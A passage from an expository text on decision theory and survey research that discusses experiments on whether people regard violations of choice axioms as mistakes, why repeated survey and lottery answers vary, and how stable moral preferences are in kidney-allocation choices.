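### Accepting a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck, like Gilboa, leave it to the person to decide whether her choice was a mistake. Their experiment therefore has three stages, to find out whether she wants to follow an axiom, whether her choices break it, and what she does when she sees the conflict. The 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

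In the first stage each subject saw 18 rules for choosing between lotteries, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. She didn't know what the lotteries were, only that they paid between $0 and $30. For every rule she decided whether to let it choose for her or to make the choice herself. Six of the rules were standard axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If she picks a lottery out of three, she also picks it when one of the other two is missing |
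| Dominance | If one lottery gives a better chance than another of winning more than any given amount, she picks it |
| Transitivity | If she picks A over B and B over C, she picks A over C |
| Independence | If she picks A over B, she still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery |
| Branch independence | If two mixtures have a part in common, replacing that part in both does not change her pick |
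| Consistency | If she picks A over B once, she always does |

Six more rules were the reverse of these. The reverse of transitivity, for example, picks C over A for anyone who picked A over B and B over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck call these rules *control axioms* and made them unappealing on purpose. The last six rules were meaningless and were there to hide the connection between the other twelve.

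At the end of the session, dice selected one decision from the whole experiment for payment. If that decision was about a rule the subject had accepted, the experimenters applied the rule to lotteries she had not seen before and paid her according to the lottery it selected. If she had rejected the rule, she chose between the lotteries herself. Accepting a bad rule could therefore leave her with a lottery she didn't want. Lazy subjects had a reason to accept any rule, because doing so spared them a decision, but they had the same reason to accept the control axioms.

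The second stage consisted of 33 choices between lotteries, many adapted from experiments in which people had broken the axioms. In one choice, the first lottery offered a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75. The second offered a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75. The second dominates the first, but somebody who compares them line by line sees $9 against $1.50 and may well take the first.

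In the third stage, the subject saw each of her conflicts on a screen. The rule she had accepted appeared above the lottery choices that broke it, with an explanation of which choices would have followed the rule. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Both her original and revised decisions could be selected for payment.

### What people did with their conflicts

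On average, about 85% of the subjects accepted an axiom, and about 10% accepted its reverse. People who accepted an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, against 24% for those who had rejected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This produced 468 conflicts. In 47% of them the subject changed her lottery choices to fit the axiom, in 13% she dropped the axiom, and in 37% she left the conflict as it was. (In the remaining 3% she did something else, such as changing a lottery choice in a way that still broke the axiom.) Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistaken lottery choices and the 13% as mistaken choices of axiom. The axioms differ a great deal:

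| Axiom | Accepted it | Accepted its reverse | Conflicts | Changed lottery choice | Dropped axiom | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
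| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |

The overall 47% depends heavily on dominance, which had four questions and which most people violated at least once. If the six axioms counted equally, the figure would be 57%. Neither number estimates how often violations are mistakes in general, because Nielsen and Rehbeck chose lotteries to produce as many violations as possible.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix gives results for single questions, which are more informative. One pair of questions is close to Allais's problem. In the first, subjects chose between a certain $10 and an 80% chance of $13.50. In the second, they chose between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Independence requires the same pick in both, since the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. Of the 37 people who had accepted independence and then broke it here, fewer than a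 third (11) did what Savage did and changed their choices to fit it. Another 4 dropped the axiom, and 21 left the conflict alone.

The high figure for transitivity comes mainly from a series of questions in which subjects chose between the same lottery and various certain sums, from $14 to $16.50. These questions produced 32 of the 41 conflicts. A person who takes $14.50 rather than the lottery, but then takes the lottery rather than $15, has broken transitivity if she prefers more money to less. Most people would be embarrassed by that, and subjects corrected 22 of the 32 conflicts. The other nine conflicts were over cycles between three lotteries, like the cycle between the three flats, and in five of them subjects changed a lottery choice. Nine is too few to say much about whether people regard cycles as mistakes.

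To test consistency, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked the same question twice, using lotteries that subjects in an earlier experiment had found almost equally good. When the two answers differed, people usually changed one to match the other. If they had tossed a coin for each new answer, about a third of those who changed anything would have switched both answers and kept the conflict. At most 4 of 45 did, so they were not simply answering again at random. Still, a person who hardly cares which lottery she gets can make her answers match without thinking that either was wrong. Changing either one would count as correcting a mistake.

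### Did they want to please the experimenter?

Subjects often do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call *experimenter demand*. The experiment used control axioms, which reverse the original axioms, to measure this effect. If subjects had accepted the original axioms out of respect for authority, or to get home sooner, they should have accepted the control axioms too, but they rarely did. When subjects who had accepted a control axiom then made lottery choices that broke it, they changed their choices to fit it in only 20% of cases and dropped the axiom in 35%.

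This is good evidence that people were not agreeing with everything. It is weaker evidence that they were not trying to look sensible to the experimenters, because someone trying to do that would also accept transitivity and reject its reverse. The instructions told subjects several times that there were no right or wrong answers and that their choices did not have to agree with the rules. But they also gave an example of a rule, that anyone who likes black better than grey also likes a mixture of the two better than grey alone, and commented that "many people would find this to be a desirable rule". That example is very close to the way the experiment pictured dominance, which was the most popular axiom.

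Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball raised a related objection, which Herweg and colleagues take up: a simple picture of an axiom makes it attractive without giving subjects a reason to reject it, so any pressure on them is to accept it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball surveyed people about investing for retirement without naming a rule. They presented the same decisions in different forms, pointed out where the answers disagreed and let people reconsider over several rounds. On average, people moved towards the answers that independence requires. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that a person who never sees the rule has not said whether she wants to follow it in general. That is true, but she has also had less opportunity to guess what the researcher thinks of it. It probably matters more that the forms in this survey described the same investments, because giving two answers to one question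 is harder to defend than giving Allais's answers, which concern different lotteries.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a short online version of their experiment with 500 people, using only the independence axiom and its reverse. Three quarters accepted independence and a quarter accepted the reverse. When people's lottery choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed those choices to fit it in 31% of cases, both for independence and for the reverse. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to inattention, and people who accepted the reverse did tend to understand the instructions less well. That seems right, but if inattentive people will change their answers to fit a rule that makes no sense, then presumably some of those who changed them to fit independence were doing the same, and the experiment doesn't show which ones.

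Subjects in the same version also took a test of *cognitive reflection*, in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% against 30%). If violations of independence were mistakes that people notice when they think, one would expect people with higher scores to side with the axiom more often, but they didn't. They may have made fewer careless choices to begin with, so that the violations they did make were deliberate.

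Bayle and colleagues have since reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. They reproduced the published results with the published code, but the tendency to revise more in favour of an axiom than in favour of its reverse held up only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. For dominance, the raw revision rate was lower for the axiom than for its reverse. Subjects changed their lottery choices in 29% of conflicts with the axiom and 44% of conflicts with its reverse. Some of these comparisons use very little data. Only seven conflicts involved the reverse of consistency, so finding no difference there is only weak evidence that none exists.

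Bayle and colleagues then ran a new preregistered online experiment with 451 people, testing only irrelevant alternatives. All the main results replicated, with smaller effects. They suspect that people correct the violations they can understand, and that independence, dominance and branch independence are harder to follow because they involve mixtures of lotteries. Of the 86 papers they examined that cite the original study, 55 use it as evidence that violations of axioms are mistakes. That is a fair summary of the results for irrelevant alternatives, but not for independence, the axiom that Savage and Allais argued about.

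### People who never accepted the rule

In papers from 2024 and 2025, Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse returned to Slovic and Tversky's method. They gave people arguments against their particular choices, including Savage's case for his axiom, and then let them revise. Violations of independence largely persisted, as they had fifty years earlier. Humphrey and Kruse also identified a problem with Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which lets subjects revise only when their choices conflict with an axiom they accepted. A subject who rejects an axiom, as Allais would have rejected independence, then violates it and would willingly do so again, never reaches the revision stage.

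Herweg and colleagues designed an experiment to meet these objections and ran it in Bonn, with 237 people in the main version. They kept the three stages but used only four axioms (dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence). They left out the control axioms, since a sensible rule may look better next to a silly one. They called the rules "choice assistants", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to obey a rule. Everyone reconsidered all the choices relevant to an axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict. The screens showed what the assistant would have picked but didn't label anyone inconsistent.

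They also chose lotteries that a person might have a reason to get wrong. A computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and subjects could see what each lottery would pay for every number:

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both give a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 38% chance of paying nothing and the second a 42% chance, so the first dominates. A woman who takes the first lottery and sees the number 90 come up will know that she could have had €30 instead of nothing. If she hates that thought enough, she may take the second lottery on purpose. (She would also have something to regret if she took the second and the number was 25, but then she would at least have €9.)

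Acceptance of the axioms was lower than in Ohio, at 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. Transitivity gives the cleanest comparison because both experiments used the same picture for it, and its acceptance fell from 83% in Ohio to 68%. The missing control axioms, the new name, the language or the students may partly explain the lower acceptance.

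Herweg and colleagues then classified each person's response to each axiom. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the axiom, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Out of 948 cases, 59% involved no violation and 16% fitted neither description. Of the remaining 240 cases, 167, or nearly 70%, were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence.

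### Why the two experiments disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Herweg and colleagues report that in 29% of the intentional cases (49 of 167), the person first accepted the axiom and later gave it up. In the other 118, the person had rejected it from the start. Of the 73 people who made a mistake, 71 had accepted the axiom at the beginning.

Nielsen and Rehbeck excluded everyone who had turned the axiom down at the start. Applying the same rule to the Bonn data leaves 49 intentional violations and 71 mistakes, which lowers the intentional share from 70% to 41%. In Ohio, on the same four axioms, subjects dropped the axiom 43 times and changed their lottery choices to fit it 136 times, which would make 24% intentional. The exclusion rule therefore accounts for 29 of the 46 percentage points between the two experiments. This calculation is rough because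 the Ohio figures count every violation separately, while the Bonn figures count each person once per axiom.

The remaining 17 points must come from the design. Showing people which prizes coincide does not seem to be the cause. When Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries in the plainer format used in Ohio, the intentional shares hardly changed, except for dominance, which nobody violated once the prizes were listed in order. The lotteries themselves probably matter more. Herweg and colleagues compare the Ohio questions about dominance to optical illusions, and people who see through an illusion usually want to correct their answer. The two studies also used "consistency" for different rules. In Ohio it meant giving the same answer to the same question. In Bonn it meant treating two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same chances, even if they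 pay out on different numbers, and a person who fears regret has a reason to reject the Bonn rule.

Both ways of counting are biased. The Ohio method leaves out people who reject the axiom on principle, which makes violations look more like mistakes than they are. The Bonn method includes them, but it also includes people who may not reject the axiom. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a subject who declines a choice assistant may agree with the axiom, expect to follow it without help and prefer to make her own decisions. If she then breaks it by accident and doesn't bother to revise her answers, the Bonn method counts the violation as intentional, because it counts a violation as a mistake only if the subject changes at least one answer.

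Herweg and colleagues argue that tiredness does not explain their result, because people with intentional violations changed their minds about the axiom far more often than people who had made mistakes. This makes tiredness a less likely explanation for the 49 who gave an axiom up, but it does not address the 118 who had turned an axiom down and did not change their minds.

Results from their own plain-format group give some reason to worry about those 118. In that format, the two questions that test consistency are identical, and nothing on the screen suggests regret. Yet 27% of people answered them differently at least once, and 71% of the clear cases were classified as intentional. It is hard to see why most of these people would have done this on purpose. Some may have wanted to vary their answers, but many probably just left their answers unchanged when they could have revised them.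 If so, 70% is too high a figure for intentional violations in the main experiment as well.

### Conflicts that people leave alone

The hardest participants to interpret are those in Ohio who accepted an axiom, saw that they had broken it and changed nothing. This happened in more than a third of all conflicts and in nearly half of those over dominance and independence. Under Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition, these violations are not recognised mistakes, but they are not quite intentional either, since the participants still say they want to follow the axiom.

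Some of these people were probably tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts alone the first time they faced one for a given axiom and 40% the last time. That increase may be due to chance, but in another version of the experiment, in which subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which was not due to chance. The stakes were also low, so a person could know that an answer was wrong and still not think it worth correcting. The lotteries in a question differed by a little under $1.75 in average value, and Nielsen and Rehbeck found that only 46% of subjects would give up $1 to have their revised answers count for even one axiom.

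Others may not have understood the explanation. People left the most conflicts unresolved for the three axioms that involve mixtures. In the online version, people who left a conflict alone tended to score lower on reflection and on understanding the task than people who dropped the axiom. Anyone who didn't understand the explanation was shown the conflict without recognizing it, so the experiment never really reached its third stage for them.

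Some people may also have understood perfectly well and wanted to keep both the rule and the choice that conflicted with it. The instructions offered this as a possibility, and Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that a preference for a rule can clash with a preference in one case without the person having to abandon either. For example, a man may believe that one should always tell the truth, tell his aunt that he likes a scarf he dislikes, and on reflection stand by both. In the experiment, though, the rule was supposed to apply to every lottery, so a subject who kept both had either accepted the rule as only mostly right or had no settled view about this case. If she had no settled view, her lottery choice could not be a mistake, because there was no correct answer.

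*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice *improvable* if a planner with the same information and goals as the person, but with perfect powers of calculation, would choose differently. A shortcut that saves effort may be the best thing for the person to use, and so not a mistake, and still be improvable by a planner who can calculate without effort. The tired subject's conflict fits this description. But the planner has to know the person's goals before improving anything, and a person who has kept both the rule and the choice that breaks it has not shown which of the two expresses those goals.

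Asking these people how confident they are in their answers would not sort them reliably. Bernheim and colleagues compared ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, though they did not let anyone revise. They found that low confidence often does not mean that a person thinks she could have chosen better. She may only be unsure whether the lottery will pay, or find the options about equally good. It would be better to raise the stakes, have each person explain the rule in her own words, and then ask again. If she still kept both, tiredness and confusion would be poor explanations.

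A changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one. If someone accepts a rule before she knows how it will apply to her choices, breaks it, and then changes the answer that broke it, she has judged that answer by a standard she already held. This is better evidence of a mistake than Savage could offer, and it is strongest where people revise much more readily to follow the rule than to follow its reverse. But, as in Savage's case, it does not show that she preferred the new answer all along. One participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online version said that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make, and used the rule to decide all of them. People like this may have had no preference until they applied the rule.

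Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a financial adviser could serve a client better by giving her what an axiom recommends rather than what she chose, if she wants to follow the axiom. That is reasonable when she has seen that her choice conflicts with the axiom and has changed the choice. When she has seen the conflict and kept her choice, she has endorsed both the axiom and the choice, and the adviser has no better reason to overrule one than the other. Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly setting aside a good choice is a worse error than accepting a poor one, because these methods serve to justify overruling people. On that view, the adviser should let her choice stand unless she changes it herself.

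## People who answer the same question differently

The subjects in Ohio and Bonn could review their answers and change them. People who answer surveys rarely can, so a researcher looking for their mistakes has only the answers to work with. One simple rule would be to ask each question several times, count the answer a person keeps giving as her preference, and count any other answer as an error. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have all repeated questions, and they disagree about what the changes in people's answers mean.

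### Voters who changed sides

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers from the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same Americans about foreign aid, civil rights and other policies. The political scientist Philip Converse then compared their answers. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between answers given two years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the earlier answers didn't help predict the later ones.

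Converse doubted that so many people had really changed their minds. The overall totals hardly moved, so almost equal numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction. Answers given four years apart also matched about as well as answers given two years apart, but they should have matched less well if people had kept changing their minds. He proposed that some respondents held a firm opinion that never changed, and that the rest had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random, to be polite or to hide their ignorance. Such a random answer is a *non-attitude*. This model fitted the answers to a question about the government's role in housing and electric power almost perfectly, and the other questions fairly well.

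If Converse was right, the simple rule fails for both repeated and changed answers. A respondent with no opinion may repeat an answer by chance, and when she changes it she has not made an error, because she had no opinion to misreport.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the inconsistency to vague questions. A person with a settled view may place that view at a different point on the scale each time they answer a vague question. Once Achen had estimated and allowed for the error this caused, almost all the inconsistency disappeared.

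A simple correction of this kind needs three interviews. Suppose each answer is a true attitude plus an error, the errors in different interviews are unrelated, and the questions are equally reliable each time. *Reliability* here means the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in true attitudes. If any real changes of attitude in the second interval are also unrelated to those in the first, then

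reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

where r12 is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.40, the reliability is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.40, which is 0.40. Dividing an observed correlation by the reliability gives the correlation between true attitudes, here exactly 1. Nobody has changed their mind, and all the movement is error. If the four-year correlation had been 0.32 instead, the reliability would be 0.50 and the true attitudes would correlate at 0.80 over two years and 0.64 over four. Achen's own model was more elaborate, but the finding that had puzzled Converse, correlations that do not fall with time, is what makes the corrected attitudes look so stable.

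The same correlations fit Converse's explanation equally well. Take a question with two possible answers, each equally popular. In one population, 40% of people have a firm opinion and 60% toss a coin. In the other, everyone has a firm opinion but gives the wrong answer about 18% of the time. Both produce a correlation of 0.40 between any two interviews, and they continue to agree after a third:

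| | 40% firm, 60% toss a coin | All firm, 18% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in two interviews | 70% | 70% |
| Same answer in three interviews | 55% | 55% |
| Same answer in four interviews | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Two answers each way in four interviews | 22.5% | 13.5% |

A researcher would need a fourth interview to tell these populations apart, and Converse and Achen had only three. Real surveys offer more than two answers, and real people differ in more ways than in this example, which gives a researcher slightly more evidence. Still, it is not surprising that the two could study the same interviews and disagree about whether most of the public had opinions.

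Each side also had other evidence. Converse pointed out that the same team had written questions on other subjects that people answered consistently, so it was unlikely to have written these ones badly. Achen found that people differed only slightly in how much error their answers contained, which counts against the theory that nearly all the randomness comes from one part of the population. He also noted that Converse had reworded his questions for congressional candidates because the originals were too simplistic to answer easily.

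The best evidence for non-attitudes comes from studies that don't rely on repeating questions. Smith reports that when interviewers explicitly offer "don't know" as an answer, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 survey that asked Americans to place themselves between liberal and conservative, it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. Some of these people may have had a view and chosen "don't know" because it was easier, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. Smith concludes that attitudes and non-attitudes differ by degree, and that both camps separated them too sharply. He adds that anyone who assumes a stable attitude behind each response will treat any variation as error, so the variation can't be evidence that the attitude exists.

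### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations. In a 1980 survey, only about half of the respondents gave the same answer in June as in January to questions about relations with Russia and about government services, and about 30% would have done so by chance. They argued that calling the changes measurement error only renames unexplained variation, since nobody had said what the error consisted of. They also argued that it doesn't help to call some opinions less "crystallised" than others if the only sign of this is that people change their answers.

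"A Simple Theory of the Survey Response" (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes that most people have reasons on both sides of most political questions. They answer by averaging the reasons that happen to come to mind, and recent thoughts come to mind more easily. One teacher said emphatically that the government should spend more, because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers seem to have been sincere, and there was no sign that the teacher had misspoken.

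Zaller and Feldman tested this in 1987 by having people talk about their answers in two interviews a month apart. Of those who described their thoughts just after answering, 36% to 48%, depending on the issue, showed some conflict. About three quarters of those asked to think aloud before answering did. The balance of people's remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.7 when the remarks came after the answer and 0.4 when they came before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to errors in recording the answers. But people who spoke after answering may also have produced reasons to suit their answer, a problem that doesn't affect the lower figure.

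Suppose a voter has ten reasons that are equally likely to come to mind, seven for more spending and three against. If she thinks of only one, she will favour more spending 70% of the time. If she thinks of three different ones and goes with the majority, she will favour it 82% of the time. If she considers all ten, she will always favour it. Achen's correction would pick up her steady leaning, even though she may not have formed an opinion before anyone asked.

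Her leaning also depends on what the interviewer has just talked about. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. When the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73% were willing. A researcher who always asked the questions in the same order could find stable attitudes with either order, but the attitudes would differ, and repetition alone gives no reason to prefer one result over the other.

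### Varying an answer on purpose

Voters who have forgotten what they said two years ago can't be varying their answers on purpose. To test whether people ever do this, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015; final version 2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, made the repetition obvious. They had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, the same questions came up several times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, each question came up three times in a row, and the instructions said so. The experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen decision from these two parts, so that nobody had a reason to collect a mix of lotteries.

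In the first part, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. Even when they knew they were about to see the same question three times in a row, 71% did so. Their answers varied almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. One such question was a choice between a lottery with an even chance of paying 50 cents or $4.50 and a lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. Even when the repetitions came in a row, 45% of the students varied their answers to it.

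Forgetfulness can't explain this, and carelessness is unlikely. On the hard questions, students took a median of 7 seconds over the first of the three repetitions and 2 seconds over each of the others. Those 2 seconds were about as long as they took to repeat an answer when one lottery was plainly better, so they do not seem to have weighed the options again. In the first part, the computer also sometimes offered to choose for them by tossing a coin for 5 cents, and 29% accepted at least once.

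At the end, the experimenters asked students who had chosen different options why they had done so. Two coders classified the replies, and they agreed on 52 students who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row. Of these, 41 said they had done it deliberately, 6 had changed their minds and 1 was indifferent. None called it a mistake. People are not always reliable about their reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson found, but here the reasons are consistent with the evidence from the timing and the coin. Answers also varied in short follow-up experiments, among half of a group with stakes ten times as high, 34% of a group choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of a group dividing money among themselves and two others.

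Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their experiment rules out changing tastes only if tastes do not change within a few seconds, an assumption that seems reasonable for most people. Ordinary slips and moods could still explain some of the variation, since 23% of the students varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart but never when they were in a row. Later work suggests that a taste for randomising is common. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), people could choose to randomise openly, and most did so in most of the questions. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview of the field, people who like to randomise in one kind of decision also tend to like it in others.

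The simple rule would discard something these students wanted, but they may have been wrong to want it. One student hoped "to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Suppose a student chooses the riskier lottery above twice and the safer one once, and one of these three choices counts. She then has a one-in-three chance of $4.50, which is lower than if she had always chosen the riskier lottery. She also has a one-in-three chance of getting only 50 cents, which could not happen if she had always chosen the safer one. If she maximises expected utility, the mixture cannot be better for her than the better of the two lotteries. For example, if she values the riskier one at 10 and the safer one at 9, the mixture is worth about 9.7.

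Agranov and Ortoleva's preferred model describes someone who isn't sure how much risk she can stand but may still like a compromise between two options. Students who gave Allais's answers were also slightly more likely to vary their choices (a correlation of 0.22). Savage would presumably have regarded both habits as errors, while Allais presumably wouldn't have regarded either as one. The evidence that people vary their answers on purpose shows that not all of the variation is a failure to say what they meant. But it doesn't settle whether a planner should respect the variation, because a deliberate answer can still be mistaken.

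### Who should get the kidney?

Unlike choices between lotteries, the choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) would affect someone other than the chooser. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be analysed, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

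In three of the six pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient. The other three were harder. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and the second would gain 20, but the first had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependent. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. The participants as a group split 53% to 47%.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched the choice she made more often. It averaged over 99% for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the hard ones. A person at 86% would give two different answers about a quarter of the time if asked twice. Even someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would score about 59% on average. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

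Few of the inconsistent answers were misclicks. After each choice, a window asked the participant to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and people went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. They would not notice a mistake in weighing the patients at that point, though, because they still had the same considerations in mind. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. On the hard pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds to give an answer that went against their usual choice and 6 seconds to give one that agreed with it.

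Boerstler and colleagues think that close calls are the main reason people change their answers. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of a patient, used these weights to score the patients, and found that people changed their answers more often when the two scores were close. The method itself produces part of this link, because a fifth of the answers used to estimate the weights came from the repeated pairs. If someone split her answers evenly on a pair, her estimated weights would tend to give those two patients similar scores.

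People may also have used different weights on different days. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, although these used all of each person's sessions and so were more precise. For a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule, the session models agreed on only 89%, because a single session is too short to identify the rule exactly. So roughly half of the disagreement between a person's own sessions could come from too little data, and the rest probably reflects real changes in how the person answered.

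### Unsteady answers and unsteady weights

It matters to anyone trying to learn a person's preferences whether the weights change or only the answers do. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated people, whose preferences they could set in advance. Each simulated person has a weight for every feature of a patient, such as years of life gained. She multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get the patient's utility, and chooses the patient with the higher utility.

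Keswani and colleagues made her answers vary in two ways. With *response noise*, her weights stay fixed and a random number is added to the difference between the two utilities, much as in the random utility model. With *preference noise*, she draws new weights before every question, scattered around a central set. In symbols, the chance that she chooses the patient whom her central weights favour is

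response noise: Φ(g / σ)

preference noise: Φ(g√d / (σD))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the difference in utility under the central weights, σ sets the amount of noise and d is the number of features. D is the overall size of the difference between the patients, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature.

These formulas can give the same probability for one pair of patients and very different probabilities for another. Suppose σ and g are both 1 and D equals √d. She then makes her usual choice 84% of the time with either kind of noise. If every difference between the patients is tripled, so that two extra years of life become six and one extra year of waiting becomes three, she makes her usual choice 99.9% of the time with response noise. With preference noise she still makes it 84% of the time, because g and D both triple. Tripling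 the differences doesn't help her decide how much a year of waiting counts against a year of life.

The simulations compared random questions with *active learning*, in which a program uses the answers so far to choose the question that should be most informative. With response noise, the better of two active methods learned faster than random questioning even at high noise levels, and at one fairly high level it was ahead after 20 questions. At almost every level of preference noise, neither active method had much advantage over random questioning. One possible reason, based on the formulas, is that larger differences between the options in a pair make answers more dependable only with response noise, so only then can the program look for pairs that will produce a dependable answer.

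However, the two conditions are not quite comparable. Each feature ranged from 1 to 10, so for pairs drawn at random from that range, the same σ disturbs the difference in utility about four times as much under preference noise as under response noise. Some of the contrast between the conditions may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than its source.

Repeating one question cannot show which formula describes a participant, but the difference between the formulas suggests a test that might. A researcher could find a pair of patients over whom she wavers, enlarge all the differences between them in proportion, and see whether her answers become consistent. If they do, she probably has fixed weights and applies them unsteadily, and it makes some sense to call her rarer answers errors. If she keeps wavering, she may be truthfully reporting what matters to her each time she answers.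 Her central weights would then be an average of her preferences that she may never have held on any one day. Real people could both apply their weights unsteadily and change them from one answer to the next. Their weights might also change with the size of the differences, which would spoil the test.

### Judgement and taste

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, treats differences between people's answers as a fault when the question is a matter of judgement. By this they mean a question on which people who answer carefully should come close to agreeing, even if nobody can check the answer. Setting an insurance premium is one example. When they had underwriters at one company price the same cases independently, two underwriters typically differed by 55%, while the company's executives had expected about 10%. The underwriters could not all be right, and a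 customer's premium depended on which of them set it. The book treats variation between one person's judgements on different occasions as a fault for the same reason. It accepts differences in matters of taste, such as music.

The distinction seems right for insurance, because an overcharged customer gains nothing when the next one pays too little, so pricing errors do not cancel out. It is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know whether a question has a correct answer, because she needs to know that to classify it. "Which film would you rather see?" is a question about taste, but "Which film will you enjoy more?" calls for a prediction, which can be wrong. Companies that train language models on people's ratings face the same uncertainty when raters disagree.

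The kidney questions are hard to classify. Boerstler and colleagues call the answers moral preferences, but they asked who *should* get the kidney, and many people think such questions have right answers. Even someone who disagrees may object if a patient's chances depend on which day a doctor decides, on the grounds that treating like cases differently is unfair whether or not either decision is mistaken. A hospital could address this objection by adopting one rule and keeping to it, without finding out what any doctor prefers.

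The distinction also counts some mistakes about matters of taste as preferences. A passenger's choice of seat is a matter of taste, but she can still tick the wrong box. The students who divided their choices between two lotteries were expressing a taste about risk, though some may have done so because they misunderstood their chances of winning.

### Mistakes that never vary

Another defect of the simple rule is that it treats anything a person repeats as her preference, even a lasting bias like the airline passenger's leaning towards whichever seat is listed first. This would remain a problem even if researchers could explain every change in people's answers. Suppose that 20% of the variation in answers to a survey question comes from differences in people's attitudes, 30% from differences in how readily they agree with any statement, and 50% from chance. Answers from any two interviews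 will correlate at 0.50. Correcting for unreliability will raise this to 1, as if attitudes were perfectly stable, although 60% of the stable variation comes from differences in how readily people agree.

Achen considered whether a habit of agreeing could explain the correlations. To give liberal answers to both civil rights questions, a respondent had to agree with one and disagree with the other, and the same was true of the questions on foreign aid and isolationism. Yet these two pairs had the highest correlations after correction, which a habit of agreeing alone would not produce. This is a good reply to that worry, but it does not address biases that push both answers the same way, such as a wish to seem respectable to the interviewer.

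Boerstler and colleagues dealt with another bias by randomly changing which patient appeared on the left and the order in which the features were listed. A participant who always chose the patient on the left would therefore have chosen each patient about half the time. These unstable answers would be a sign that the method was working, because they would reveal a bias that a fixed order would hide. But researchers can only randomize details they already suspect should not matter.

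Researchers can't remove the effect of a patient's weight by shuffling, because some participants may sincerely think that weight matters. In one of the easy pairs, the patient whom nearly everyone chose had waited six years longer, would be able to work more hours and was not obese. Participants' answers to that pair were more than 99% stable. Some participants may have counted obesity against the other patient in every session, but would say, if asked, that it shouldn't count.

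## Lottery choices compared with tasks that have a right answer

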